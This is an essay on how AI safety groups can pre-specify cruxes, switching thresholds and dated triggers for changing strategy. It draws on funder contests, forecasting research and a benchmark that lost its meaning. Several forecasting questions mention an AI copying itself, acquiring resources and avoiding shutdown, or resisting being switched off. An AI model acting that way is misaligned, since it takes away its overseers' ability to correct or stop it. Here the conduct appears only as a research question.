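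The method generally examines each assumption by itself, because four vulnerable assumptions already produce fifteen combinations. This is a greater weakness for AI than it was for the Army, because assumptions about AI tend to fail together. Unexpectedly fast progress could alarm governments into hiring specialists, make the course out of date, and leave too little time for fellows to gain influence. Dewar and colleagues allow exceptions for combinations with clear effects of their own, and a safety group should probably make at least one exception, for fast progress.

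There isn't much evidence that any of this leads to better decisions. Dewar and colleagues concede that nothing in the short term can prove a planning method works, so they judge it by whether planners find it useful, which is a low bar. Dewar's book gives a more telling example from late 2000, when RAND's team pointed out to a manufacturing company that its plans assumed the economy would keep booming. The head of planning was taken aback but agreed to look at some downturns. RAND's team had identified the right assumption, but the market fell before the company had finished looking at them.

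### How sure the group has to be

Knowing which claim matters doesn't tell a group how unsure of it to become before changing course. For that, it needs rough estimates of how well each strategy would do if the claim were true and if it were false. The units don't matter as long as they are the same throughout. For the fellowship, where the alternative is technical grants, the staff might guess:

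| | Claim true | Claim false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current strategy | a1 = 10 | a0 = 2 |
| Alternative | b1 = 6 | b0 = 7 |

Call the group's credence in the claim p and the cost of switching k. Carrying on is then worth, on average,

p × a1 + (1 − p) × a0

and switching is worth

p × b1 + (1 − p) × b0 − k

Switching is better when the second amount is larger than the first. Collecting the terms with p on one side gives the switching threshold. The group should switch when

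p < (b0 − a0 − k) / ((a1 − b1) + (b0 − a0))

In the formula, a1 − b1 is the loss from leaving the fellowship if the claim is true, here 4, and b0 − a0 is the loss from staying if it is false, here 5. With no switching cost, the threshold would be 5/9, or 0.56, so the staff should leave even if they thought the claim slightly more likely true than false. The switching cost of 1.4 lowers the threshold to 3.6/9, or 0.40, the 40% that the staff used when they planned their survey.

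The formula works only if one strategy is better when the claim is true and the other is better when it is false. If the alternative would do worse either way, the claim isn't a crux. MIRI was close to this position in 2024, when it rated its policy work low but every other plan even lower.

The threshold also depends on guesses about payoffs. If technical grants were worth 5 rather than 7 when the claim is false, the threshold would drop from 0.40 to 0.23, and the poor survey result that lowered the staff's confidence in the claim to 28% would no longer be a reason to close the fellowship. The alternative's payoffs are usually the hardest to estimate because the group hasn't tried it, so it makes sense to run the calculation with several sets of numbers and see whether the decision changes.

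If the funder switches to technical grants, switching back would lose it another 1.4, so it should return only if its credence rises above (5 + 1.4)/9, or about 0.71. Between 0.40 and 0.71, it should keep doing whatever it is already doing.

This gap is reasonable because changing strategy uses up money, staff and trust, and because credences shift back and forth, as views about when AGI would arrive did in 2025 and 2026. Without a gap, a group could have reorganized twice and ended up where it began.

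But the gap also means that the right strategy can depend on what an organization is already doing. At their starting credence of 70%, the staff were right to continue the fellowship, but a funder with the same beliefs that was already paying for research would have been right not to start a fellowship. When staff say the evidence supports their programme, their real reason for keeping it may be that closing it would be a nuisance.

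The switching cost is also the easiest number to inflate. After the poor survey result, the fellowship's director could save the programme without disputing the survey, by persuading colleagues that the switching cost is 2.5 instead of 1.4. That would lower the threshold to just under 28%. At a switching cost of 5, the threshold is zero, and no evidence could justify closing the programme.

The group can protect itself by estimating k before the evidence arrives and listing what it consists of, such as redundancy payments, broken contracts and months of slower work, but not money already spent. The group incurs this cost once, while the benefits may come every year. If the payoffs in the table are yearly and the new strategy would run for four years, a cost of 1.4 gives a threshold of 0.52, not 0.40. A group that expects AGI very soon has fewer years in which to recover the cost, so it has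 a stronger reason to keep its current strategy. If the group's credence lies between 0.40 and 0.56, the switching cost is its only reason to keep the current strategy, and it should look for ways to reduce that cost, perhaps by letting contracts expire.

### The Future Fund's published thresholds

The clearest published example of such thresholds comes from the Future Fund, a philanthropic arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. On 23 September 2022, Beckstead and colleagues, in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*, listed three claims with a current credence and the credences that would significantly alter the fund's thinking:

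| Claim | Current credence | Lower threshold | Upper threshold |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humanity will go extinct or lose most of its potential because it loses control of AGI | 15% | 7% | 35% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% | 45% |
| AGI will arrive by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | None |

The fund set two thresholds for most claims because it could do either less or more about AI. It offered $500,000 for a published analysis that moved one of its credences to a threshold, and $1.5 million for one that moved either of the first two credences below 3% or above 75%. It also offered smaller prizes for work that fell short of this, including $200,000 for the best critique of its position on a question, and promised at least six awards in total.

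The thresholds were demanding but not absurd. Lowering the probability of a claim from 15% to 7% takes evidence that is a little more than twice as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. The fellowship's survey result was stronger evidence than that.

Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged that entrants might doubt whether people who had spent tens of millions of dollars on AI would admit a mistake. They therefore planned to have the company Good Judgment choose an outside jury of superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting events. If the jury thought the fund had wrongly refused an entrant one of the largest prizes, the fund would pay that entrant at least $200,000. But the jury couldn't change the fund's credence or its grants, and the fund kept the final say on all prizes.

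Even this example lacked some parts of a commitment. The credences were Beckstead's and not necessarily the team's. The fund wrote that a large change in its views would affect how it allocated hundreds of millions of dollars, but it didn't say what it would stop funding at 7% or start funding at 35%. It also gave no payoffs, so outsiders couldn't tell why the lower threshold was 7% and not 4%.

One potential entrant, Habryka, had started writing a case for higher risk but felt stuck without knowing the fund's cruxes. Beckstead replied with a link to an analysis by Joe Carlsmith, which estimates the risk by assigning a probability to each of a series of premises, and invited people to argue with those probabilities. Anyone who wants to be persuaded would do well to publish the premises in the table itself.

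Perhaps the most important objection was that the fund had asked about the wrong things. In a comment, MichaelDickens argued that it would be very hard to cut the 15% risk estimate to 1.5%, but much easier to change the fund's estimate of the cost of solving alignment by a factor of ten. Either change would have the same effect on how much good a dollar spent on AI does. The contest did not cover this question of tractability, or how much progress extra effort would produce. Beckstead replied that the prize was an experiment and that they had started with something they could communicate and judge fairly cleanly.

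That is a fair reason to design a contest this way, but a strategy still needs to account for tractability because it directly affects the payoffs in the formula. A funder whose estimate never moved from 15% could still have good reason to leave the field if it learned that its grants made no difference. David Johnston made a similar point about the reasons behind a probability. A 50% chance of disaster that comes from having no idea either way gives no reason for any particular action, but a 50% credence in a specific theory of why AI is dangerous might be a reason to halt development.

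Commenters also disagreed about whether the fund should pay only for large shifts. NunoSempere wanted it to reward every shift in proportion to its size, partly because a threshold encourages entrants to leave out evidence that points the other way. Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a shift a tenth of the way to a threshold is worth only about a hundredth as much, since it moves a tenth of the money and improves its use by a tenth as much. Unlike most other groups, a funder can move 5% of its budget when its credence moves a little, so it may need a sliding scale more than a single threshold, while an institute that has to choose one research programme needs the threshold.

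Nobody found out whether the contest would have changed the fund's strategy. The fund's team resigned on 10 November (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit*), six weeks before the contest was due to close. FTX filed for bankruptcy, and Beckstead added a note that the prizes were now very unlikely to be paid out. In their resignation letter, *The FTX Future Fund team has resigned*, Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues warned that the fund would probably fail to honour many of the grants it had already promised. Its grantees had been relying on FTX to keep paying, an assumption that had nothing to do with AI. A list of the assumptions a strategy depends on would at least have included that one, though its vulnerability is easier to see in hindsight.

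### Open Philanthropy's contest

Beckstead encouraged entrants to save their work for a similar contest at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving. The contest opened in March 2023 and asked for considerations that could affect the funder's views on when transformative AI would arrive and how likely it was to cause a catastrophe. Schukraft (2023), in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*, reported 135 entries and six prizes totalling $225,000. The winners included an argument that financial market prices do not reflect an expectation of transformative AI within 30 years and another that deceptive AI is less than 1% likely by default.

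An entry could win the contest without changing anybody's mind, and the judges sometimes rewarded a clear argument for a conclusion they rejected. When a reader asked how the contest had affected Open Philanthropy, its organizer replied that the winning entries had not collectively moved even the judges' views "a ton". The organizer added that the winners were more sceptical of AI risk than the staff because the contest had been looking for challenges, and that the staff did not share a single view. Without credences recorded before and after, outsiders can't tell whether the arguments were weak, the judges had heard most of them before, or the judges were stubborn. Any group that wants to use a switching threshold also has to decide whose credence counts, since its staff may disagree. It could name five people before the evidence arrives and use their median credence.

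Both funders asked for arguments rather than observations. An argument won't be proved true or false on a particular date, and the people it is meant to persuade usually decide whether it has succeeded. When the Future Fund asked itself what could substantially alter its views, it began its answer with "We don't know" and then mostly described the style of argument it liked.

Open Philanthropy did reward one piece of work that was closer to an observation, giving a separate $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for a tournament. From June to October 2022, participants forecast risks to humanity's survival and tried to persuade one another. Schukraft called the results the best recent challenge to Open Philanthropy's view of AI. In May 2022, before the tournament began, Open Philanthropy could have written down which forecasts would change its grants.

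## Choose observations that would tell the claims apart

Once a group knows its crux and how far its credence would have to fall to change its strategy, it needs to choose which observations to watch for. A useful observation is much more likely if the crux is true than if it is false, or the reverse, and it comes while the group can still act on it. Most news about AI provides little evidence because it is about as likely to appear either way.

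### How strong the evidence has to be

The fellowship's staff are 70% confident that governments want more AI specialists than they can find, and they would switch to technical grants if their confidence fell below 40%. Their odds would have to fall from 7/3 to below 2/3, which requires a likelihood ratio below 2/7. They therefore need an observation more than 3.5 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true.

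Suppose the staff consider asking ten ministries how long it took to fill their last AI vacancy. They guess there is a 70% chance that most of the ministries hired within three months if there is no shortage, and a 20% chance if there is one. Out of 100 possible worlds that fit what the staff know today, 70 have a shortage, and most of the ministries hired quickly in 14 of those. The other 30 have no shortage, and most of the ministries hired quickly in 21 of them. If the staff learned that most of the ministries had hired quickly, only those 35 worlds would remain, and their credence in a shortage would fall from 70% to 14/35, or 40%.

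Hiring is slow in the remaining 65 worlds, and the claim is true in 56 of those. So if quick hiring would lower the staff's credence to 40%, slow hiring has to raise it to 86%. Weighted by how likely the staff think each answer is, the two results average out at the credence they started with:

0.35 × 0.40 + 0.65 × 0.86 = 0.70

The same is true of any observation, so a plan that can only confirm a strategy is incoherent. If one answer would raise the staff's credence and the other would leave it at 70%, their expected credence would be above 70%, and they should already hold that higher figure. The campaign group that would count both an AI accident and a year without one in its favour makes this mistake.

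The rule also limits how much more confident a group should become after good news it expected. If the staff see only a 5% chance of a result that would lower their credence from 70% to 40%, then not getting that result should raise it to only about 72%.

People check whether an observation fits their claim but easily forget to ask how often they would see it if the claim were false. For example, ministries advertising AI jobs fits the claim that there is a shortage of good applicants, but a ministry with fifty good applicants for every post has to advertise too.

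The ministry question also can't improve the decision, because quick hiring would only take the credence to 40%, where the fellowship and the grants are equally good. An answer would need a likelihood ratio above 3.5 to make switching the better choice. The placement survey is more useful because a bad result would take the credence to 28%. With the payoffs from the previous section, switching would then be worth 1.08 more than staying. The staff see a 25% chance of a bad result, so the survey is worth 0.27 to them (25% of 1.08), compared with 7.6 for the fellowship itself. They shouldn't pay more than 0.27 for the survey.

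All these probabilities are guesses. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that a single probability can hide the fact that uncertainty about AI is mostly ignorance, not randomness. In its example, a die certainly has a star on one side and might have one on each of three others, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6.

A group can use ranges in the same way. Suppose the staff can say only that quick hiring has a probability of 10% to 40% if there is a shortage and 50% to 80% if there isn't. Quick hiring could then be anywhere from 1.25 to 8 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, and seeing it would leave their credence between 23% and 65%. Since 40% lies inside that range, they would do better to look for another observation than to argue about the exact figures.

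### Value of information and value of discrimination

A group with twenty candidate observations needs a way to rank them. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose 2022 tournament Open Philanthropy rewarded, uses a measure that takes account of both how far an answer would move a credence and how likely that answer is. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, measure a move from credence p to credence q by its Kullback–Leibler divergence:

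D = q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

D is zero if the credence stays where it was, and it grows quickly as the move gets larger. The value of information is the average of D over the possible answers, weighted by their probabilities. For the ministry question, with natural logarithms, D is 0.192 for the fall to 40% and 0.072 for the rise to 86%:

0.35 × 0.192 + 0.65 × 0.072 = 0.114

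This number means little by itself, so FRI divides it by the largest possible value, which is what the staff would get from learning for certain whether the claim was true. At a credence of 70%, that maximum is 0.611. The ministry question scores about 19% of the maximum, and the placement survey about 22%. Each percentage is the share of the staff's uncertainty that they can expect the answer to remove.

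The score doesn't measure whether a result could change a decision, however. If the staff started at 95%, the survey would still score 17%, even though no result could change their decision. A group can use the score to make a shortlist, then check whether any result would move its estimate across the threshold.

FRI's second measure, the *value of discrimination*, is how much less two people who disagree should expect to disagree once they both know the answer to a question. FRI measures their original disagreement by how much accuracy each person would gain by adopting the other's credence if the other were right. It repeats the calculation for each possible answer, averages the results, weighting each by a compromise between the two people's probabilities of that answer, and subtracts the average from the original disagreement.

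Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, illustrate this with Alice, who gives AI a 1% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and Bob, who gives it 40%. Both would put the risk at 90% if AI transformed economic growth by 2030, and at less than 1% if it didn't. They disagree only because Alice thinks such growth has a 1% chance and Bob thinks it has a 44% chance. Whether it happens is their double crux, and learning the answer in 2030 would remove more than 99% of their disagreement.

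The value can also be negative, when people would interpret the same event in opposite ways. Rosenberg and colleagues point out that a new law on AI might make AI safer, but it might also mean that something alarming had pushed the government to act. Two people who each noticed only one of these possibilities would disagree more after the law passed than before.

A test isn't good just because both sides accept it, either. *The Role of Active Inference in Conscious Awareness* comes from a project in which supporters of rival theories of consciousness designed experiments together. It warns that when every theory has to make a prediction about every test, the parties can end up testing something peripheral. The fellowship's director and its critic could likewise agree to count applications, because neither would have to concede anything whatever the count was.

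### Asking experts what would change their minds

From May 2022 to October 2023, FRI tried to find out whether careful interviews would produce more informative questions about AI risk than the ones people were already forecasting on public websites. Its staff interviewed 21 experts, mostly people worried about AI, and three superforecasters. Each interview took about an hour and went roughly like this:

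1. The expert gives a probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and says what mainly drives the risk.
2. The interviewer asks for events that could happen by an early date, often 2030, that are at least 10% likely, and that would raise this probability a lot.
3. The expert picks the best one, makes it more concrete, and says what the probability of extinction would be if it happened.
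4. They do the same for two later dates, while the interviewer draws the answers as a branching tree.

FRI's writers then turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions. For instance, "Lots of people lose control of their lives to an AI" became a list of events that includes an AI system keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens out of a national election. Eight superforecasters made one-minute guesses about all 75 questions. FRI used these guesses, along with rankings by people who knew the experts' views, to narrow down the questions. The superforecasters then spent about twenty minutes on each remaining question.

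Among questions due by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold (p = 0.025). For later dates they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few questions and raters that the difference could have been chance. The highest-scoring question, at 6.34% of the maximum, was whether AI would accidentally kill more than a million people by 2050 and the world would then fail to reduce the danger. The question about people whom AI systems shut out of elections, bank accounts or housing by 2030 was second, at 3.55%. The best popular question scored 0.28%, and two others, one about AI-made films and one about chess, scored zero.

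As McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge, it is not very surprising that questions written to be informative were more informative than questions that happened to be popular. The averages are also sensitive to individual answers. One superforecaster gave the 2030 question about elections and bank accounts a score of 25%, while the other seven averaged about 0.5%. This person gave the event only a 1 in 200 chance, but would have raised their estimate of extinction from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. By the averaging rule, they should also halve their estimate if 2030 passes without it.

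A safety group could learn as much from FRI's mistakes as from its scores. The interviewers asked experts how much each event would change their minds but not how likely it was, and later regretted it, because neither number is much use without the other. Experts tended to suggest dramatic events that would probably never happen. To save the experts' time, FRI also asked colleagues who knew their views well to choose questions for them. This failed badly for the 2030 questions. When the experts scored the set themselves, they ranked second a question that FRI had picked at random from those nobody had rated highly. A group that wants to know what would persuade its critics or its board should ask them directly.

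The process was laborious, with more than twenty interviews, 75 questions and eight question writers. McCaslin and colleagues suggest writing only one or two questions per interview in future. A small institute could interview three staff members and two outsiders in about a day, then spend another day wording the questions.

Nobody yet knows whether people change their minds in the way they predict. Many of the forecasters at first contradicted themselves, for example by rating extinction together with some other event as more likely than extinction alone. Their estimates also moved for reasons that weren't on the list. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, the superforecasters' average probability of extinction rose from 0.25% to 0.94%, because two of them had become more worried. McCaslin and colleagues think the cause may have been events in those months or the exercise of imagining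 scenarios. A group that tracks only its chosen observations could miss a change this large.

### Eight weeks of argument

FRI's other study followed its 2022 tournament, in which experts and superforecasters argued for four months without changing each other's views much (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*). Some readers thought the two sides hadn't really engaged with each other, so in April and May 2023 FRI recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and paid them to argue for eight weeks. The typical sceptic put in 80 hours and the typical worried participant 31. Participants read background material, debated online, and met in pairs on video calls where each had to summarize the other's view.

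They learned to do that well, but they didn't converge much. The worried group's median probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a practically permanent collapse, fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The arguments only partly explain the worried group's small fall, since three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because governments and the public had started to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

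The participants worked with FRI's staff to come up with about 250 possible cruxes that someone could check by 2030, and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives median answers for five of them.

| Observation by 2030 | Worried group: its probability | Their risk estimate if it happens | Sceptics: its probability | Their risk estimate if it happens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% | 1% | 1% |
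| Three of five named alignment researchers say their own risk estimate has halved | 20% | 6% | 3% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts extinction from AI at 5% or more | 30% | 28% | 5% | 1% |
| Experts chosen by the worried group agree that there is a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year from 2023 | 25% | 25% | 10% | 0.1% |

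The METR question would narrow the disagreement most. For the median pair of opponents, knowing the answer would shrink the gap from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average, or by roughly 5%. The median member of either group would learn nothing from economic growth, which people often discuss as a sign of approaching danger, or from a law requiring tests of AI models.

Perhaps eight weeks of discussion could not have achieved more. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had worked on joint studies with their opponents. About 34% reported that somebody's beliefs had changed, 24% that nobody's had, and 41% that it was complicated. Unlike FRI's participants, who had to imagine their data, these scholars had seen actual data.

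### Why the long-run estimates barely moved

Part of the explanation is arithmetic. Someone who puts the probability of catastrophe at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%, because the average of their possible future estimates would then exceed 0.1%. Much could also change in the seventy years between 2030 and 2100. Rosenberg and colleagues add that people interpret a vaguely described event according to what they already believe. If told that an AI had resisted being switched off, a worried person might imagine it defying a government, while a sceptic might imagine a case that only technically met the conditions.

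Better questions may exist, and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) has invited readers to suggest some. In its summary of the study, though, FRI doubts that any single question could do much to reduce the disagreement, because people who had one would already disagree less. Alice and Bob have such a question and still disagree because they differ on how likely the event is, so FRI's reasoning isn't quite right. The METR question was less effective because the two sides differed on both how likely the event was and what it would mean.

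Some famous milestones would be weak evidence for either view. For example, both groups gave a probability of about 90% to AI that outperforms people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Accuracy so far hasn't separated the groups either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 questions from the 2022 tournament that had resolved by mid-2025.

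A safety group should therefore not expect any one result in the next few years to settle how dangerous AI is. If its strategy depends directly on its estimate of that danger, the estimate will probably be about the same when its plan ends. It would be more honest to call the estimate a premise than to attach a trigger that will almost certainly never matter.

Most choices between strategies don't depend so directly on the chance of extinction. A funder that supports AI safety when it puts the risk at 25% would surely still do so at 20%. It has to decide whether to pay for fellowships or research, and that depends on narrower claims, such as whether ministries hire the fellows. Staff often start out unsure about such claims, and the evidence can come within a year or two. The test at Google DeepMind that compared sparse autoencoders with a simpler method was enough to redirect a research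 team, though it couldn't measure the chance of extinction by 2100.

The scores support the same conclusion. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a person who puts the risk at 20% and would raise that estimate to 28% if AI learned to copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, or lower it to 15.7% otherwise. With a 35% chance of that happening, the question scores 2%, which was typical of the worried group's best questions. The fellowship survey scores about ten times as much. Its probabilities are invented, and a real staff would probably be less sure what a bad year of placements meant, but even a much less informative survey would score above 2%.

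The table also lists events that people don't expect but that would greatly change their minds. The worried group saw a 5% chance that its chosen experts would agree on a theoretical solution to alignment by 2030, but such agreement would cut its estimate from 25% to 2%. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events green flags if they lower the estimate and red flags if they raise it. They are poor questions to spend a research budget on, but writing a response to one takes little effort. MIRI would need a better alternative before it left policy work, so an event like this is the obvious candidate for a written response.

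Each group's most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. A trusted colleague who changes their mind has usually learned something, but this signal is a bad foundation for a whole field. If every institute waits for the others to become less worried, none will act first on the evidence that should make them less worried. One of the five researchers in the question was Nate Soares of MIRI, who would need evidence other than his own change of mind.

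### Whether the evidence can come in time

An observation can be very informative and still come too late to guide strategy. McCaslin and colleagues found a hint of this problem when they surveyed 11 worried experts. Questions about 2050 and 2070 were much more informative to these experts than questions about 2030 (an average score of 5.9%, against 0.63%), but few of them would have wanted to wait until 2050 to choose a strategy.

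*There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) makes the best-known argument that nobody should wait. It begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Latané and Darley let smoke into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. In later versions, a student alone reacted 75% of the time, but a student sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke reacted only 10% of the time.

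Yudkowsky thinks the students had enough evidence but were afraid of looking foolish. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, since most alarms are false. It gets people to leave because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody is embarrassed to go. Yudkowsky expects no event to do this for AGI. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) quotes the essay's prediction that people who insist on waiting for one will at best not act "until it's too late to help much".

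Yudkowsky is criticizing people who wait for some unspecified event, so his argument doesn't count against triggers set in advance. He imagines learning that aliens will land in thirty years. Anyone who proposed waiting would need a schedule of what to do and when to start, and those without "a worked table of timed responses" would just be procrastinating. A pre-specified strategy is a table of that kind. It also deals with the embarrassment, at least inside one organization. If the board has already agreed that 14 placements mean no new class, the person who says so in July 2028 isn't being disloyal to the director.

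Grace (2021) replied to Yudkowsky in *Beyond fire alarms*. AI Impacts (2021), a research group that studies the future of AI, summarizes the essay as saying that fire alarms are the wrong way to think about the public conversation on AGI. One reader took its main point to be that most real risks don't come with a fire alarm. The reader accepted this but thought it was bad news, because people then have no shared signal that it is time to act, and such signals don't appear unless somebody pays to set them up.

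Events since then give Grace some support. In 2023 it became respectable to worry about AI, which surprised MIRI, even though no single event had proved the danger. But respectability did not bring the halt that MIRI wants, so Yudkowsky could reply that the public has seen signs of danger and still not acted. An individual organization can learn from both of them. It can set its own alarm, and it needs agreement from only a few named people, not the whole world, before it acts.

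*Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposes a method for finding early signs. Experts identify milestones on the way to some powerful form of AI, then draw a map with arrows from each milestone to those it would help bring about. A milestone with many outgoing arrows is called a canary, after the birds that miners used to detect bad air. Reaching it would make progress likely on several fronts at once. A safety group could draw the same kind of map for its own strategy, including laws, budgets and hiring decisions as well as technical advances.

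The map shows what comes first, but not how long the rest will take. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni has also proposed canaries for AI, but a contributor to the forum discussion *New article from Oren Etzioni* objected that they help only if there is ample time between the canaries' collapse and AGI. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that anyone who names their personal fire alarm should also say how much warning it would give. Another reader pointed out that there may be no warning, just as someone rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a 1 always expects to need twenty more rolls, even just before the 1 comes up.

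A third reader had listed a computer's victory at Go among the things to expect before the end, and became far more worried when it happened. The list apparently didn't include a response, so the only result was more worry.

Early evidence is usually weaker, so a group often has to choose between a good observation and a timely one. A weak early sign can still justify an inexpensive step that makes a more expensive one easier later. The placement survey ends on 30 June 2028, soon enough to cancel that autumn's class but too late to save the money spent on the class of autumn 2027. To get evidence before that class starts, the funder could count how many fellows already have a job offer when they finish in June 2027. If a low count is only twice as likely when the claim is false as when it is true, it would lower the staff's credence from 70% to 54%, which is not enough to close the fellowship.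 But at 54% the cost of switching is the only reason to keep the fellowship going, so the staff could reduce that cost by hiring the next year's teachers on short contracts.

When the survey result arrives, the staff shouldn't simply apply both likelihood ratios, because few offers in June and few jobs a year later are partly the same evidence, and counting it twice can cause a large error. For example, taken one at a time, the four events that FRI judged most informative would multiply its superforecasters' estimate of the probability of extinction by average factors of 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. One or two extreme answers inflate the largest of these, but even so, multiplying all four together would turn an estimate of 0.25% into about 350%. When FRI asked about all four events happening together, the estimate rose by a factor of 10.7.

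## Give each observation a measure, a threshold and a date

The fellowship's funder has noted that ministries might stop needing junior analysts, and that the sign would be ministries closing their entry-level schemes. If one ministry paused its scheme and another halved its intake, the staff could argue for years about whether the need was disappearing. To avoid that argument, the funder has to decide beforehand what it will count, who will supply the figure, what threshold would change its strategy and when it will check.

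### From a vague sign to a trigger

The funder might write:

| Part | What the funder writes down |
| --- | --- |
| Measure | How many of the twelve ministries that have hired fellows took applications for an entry-level policy scheme in the past twelve months |
| Source | The government's public jobs site, read by the outside survey firm |
| Threshold | Five or fewer, at two checks in a row |
| Dates | 1 March and 1 September, from 2027 to 2029 |
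| Response | The next class admits only people with five years' experience |
| If the source disappears | The survey firm telephones the twelve ministries |
| If the measure stops making sense | The adjudicator chooses a new one within sixty days, or the funder holds a full review |

The details prevent particular mistakes. Without the words "in the past twelve months", for example, a scheme that recruits only in autumn could look closed in March. The last two rows are easy to leave out, but without them nothing happens when a figure is missing, which favours the current strategy.

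A minimum duration helps separate serious events from accidents. In their question about people losing control of their lives to AI, McCaslin and colleagues also counted AI systems freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population, but only if this lasted more than a year, so a weekend's banking fault would not count. Their question about AI that seeks power required that developers had to spend over $5 million trying to disable or destroy the system. Organizations that set a threshold in money should also state which year's prices they are using.

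The source has to stay available until the question resolves. McCaslin and colleagues posted their most informative questions on Metaculus, in a series that runs until July 2100. Anyone relying on that series needs a plan in case the website closes.

Before adopting a trigger, the funder should test it against records from the past five years. If the number of open schemes fell to five in 2023 because of an election, the threshold is too high. The funder should also ask two people who didn't write the definition to count the schemes in the same records. If their counts differ, the definition needs rewording.

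### A benchmark that lost its meaning

Groups working on AI will often want to use a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which developers report their models' scores. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024, contains 500 problems from real open-source software. For each problem, a model reads a description and changes the code, which must then pass tests that the model can't see. The score became standard in announcements of new models. Eighteen months after releasing the benchmark, OpenAI stopped reporting the score and urged other developers to stop too, giving its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

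Suppose that in August 2025, when the best score was about 75%, an institute had promised to reassign its engineers if any model reached 90% by the end of 2026. They would move from measuring coding ability to finding ways to control AI systems that write code unsupervised. This trigger would have failed even though it has a measure, a source, a threshold and a date.

OpenAI had experienced engineers examine 138 problems that one of its older models couldn't solve reliably. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Many of the tests required a detail missing from the problem description, such as a function with a particular name. A model that solved every problem except the faulty ones would have scored about 84%, so models could have become excellent programmers without setting off the trigger.

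The trigger could also have gone off partly because of what a model remembered, and the institute would then have moved its engineers for the wrong reason. The problems and their solutions were public, and every model that OpenAI tested could reproduce some of them from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning showed that it knew from the software's release notes about an option that the tests required but the problem description didn't mention. If those 31 were among the 82 faulty problems, as seems likely, a model that solved them and every sound problem would have scored about 90%.

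The source then began to disappear, as OpenAI recommended another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found fewer and milder signs of memorization. A score of 90% on one benchmark isn't equivalent to 90% on another, so the institute would have had to choose a new threshold after seeing how well current models did, which is what a plan is supposed to prevent.

The institute could have promised in advance to pay an engineer to read twenty of the remaining failures once any model passed 80%, which would probably have exposed the faulty tests. It could also have said how it would convert the threshold from one benchmark to the other, for instance by running the same three models on both. Better still, it could have commissioned fifty private tasks and asked outside engineers to grade the answers. This costs more, but models can't have memorized unpublished tasks.

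### How repeated checking produces false alarms

Frequent checks create a problem that medical researchers know well, even when the measure is sound. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* explains why researchers have good reason to look at a trial's results early. The evidence may show which treatment is better long before the trial's planned end, while some patients are still receiving the worse one.

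But each additional look at the data raises the risk of a false positive. Researchers commonly call a difference between two treatments significant if one at least that large would appear less than 5% of the time when the treatments are equally good. That 5% applies to a single look. If researchers test at five evenly spaced looks and stop at the first significant result, they will find a difference between equally good treatments about 14% of the time. With ten looks the figure is nearly 20%, as the statistician Klim McPherson showed in 1974, according to *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*. The risk rises because the measured difference fluctuates by chance as data accumulate, and a team that stops as soon as the difference crosses the threshold won't see it fall back.

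A *stopping boundary* solves this by requiring stronger evidence at each look than a single test would need. McPherson calculated that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall rate of false alarms at 5%. The O'Brien–Fleming boundary, which is also common, is very strict at first and then relaxes. With five looks, the first requires a result that chance would produce about once in 200,000 trials, while the last uses a threshold of about 4%. A trial can therefore stop early for a very large effect, and lose little statistical power if it runs to the end. These calculations depend on a fixed schedule, and McPherson stressed that researchers should put the number and timing of the looks in the trial's protocol.

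Safety groups rarely have data this clean, but they face the same problem. The fellowship's staff think that even if governments are short of specialists, there is a 10% chance of fewer than 15 placements from any one class. If they apply that trigger to five classes in a row, and each year's result is independent, they have a 41% chance of closing a fellowship that meets a real need.

They could instead require two bad classes in a row, which lowers the chance to about 4% but makes a real failure harder to catch. If there is no shortage, each class has a 60% chance of a bad result. The original rule would then catch the problem by the second class 84% of the time, compared with 36% for the stricter rule. Even after five classes, the stricter rule would have missed it about a quarter of the time.

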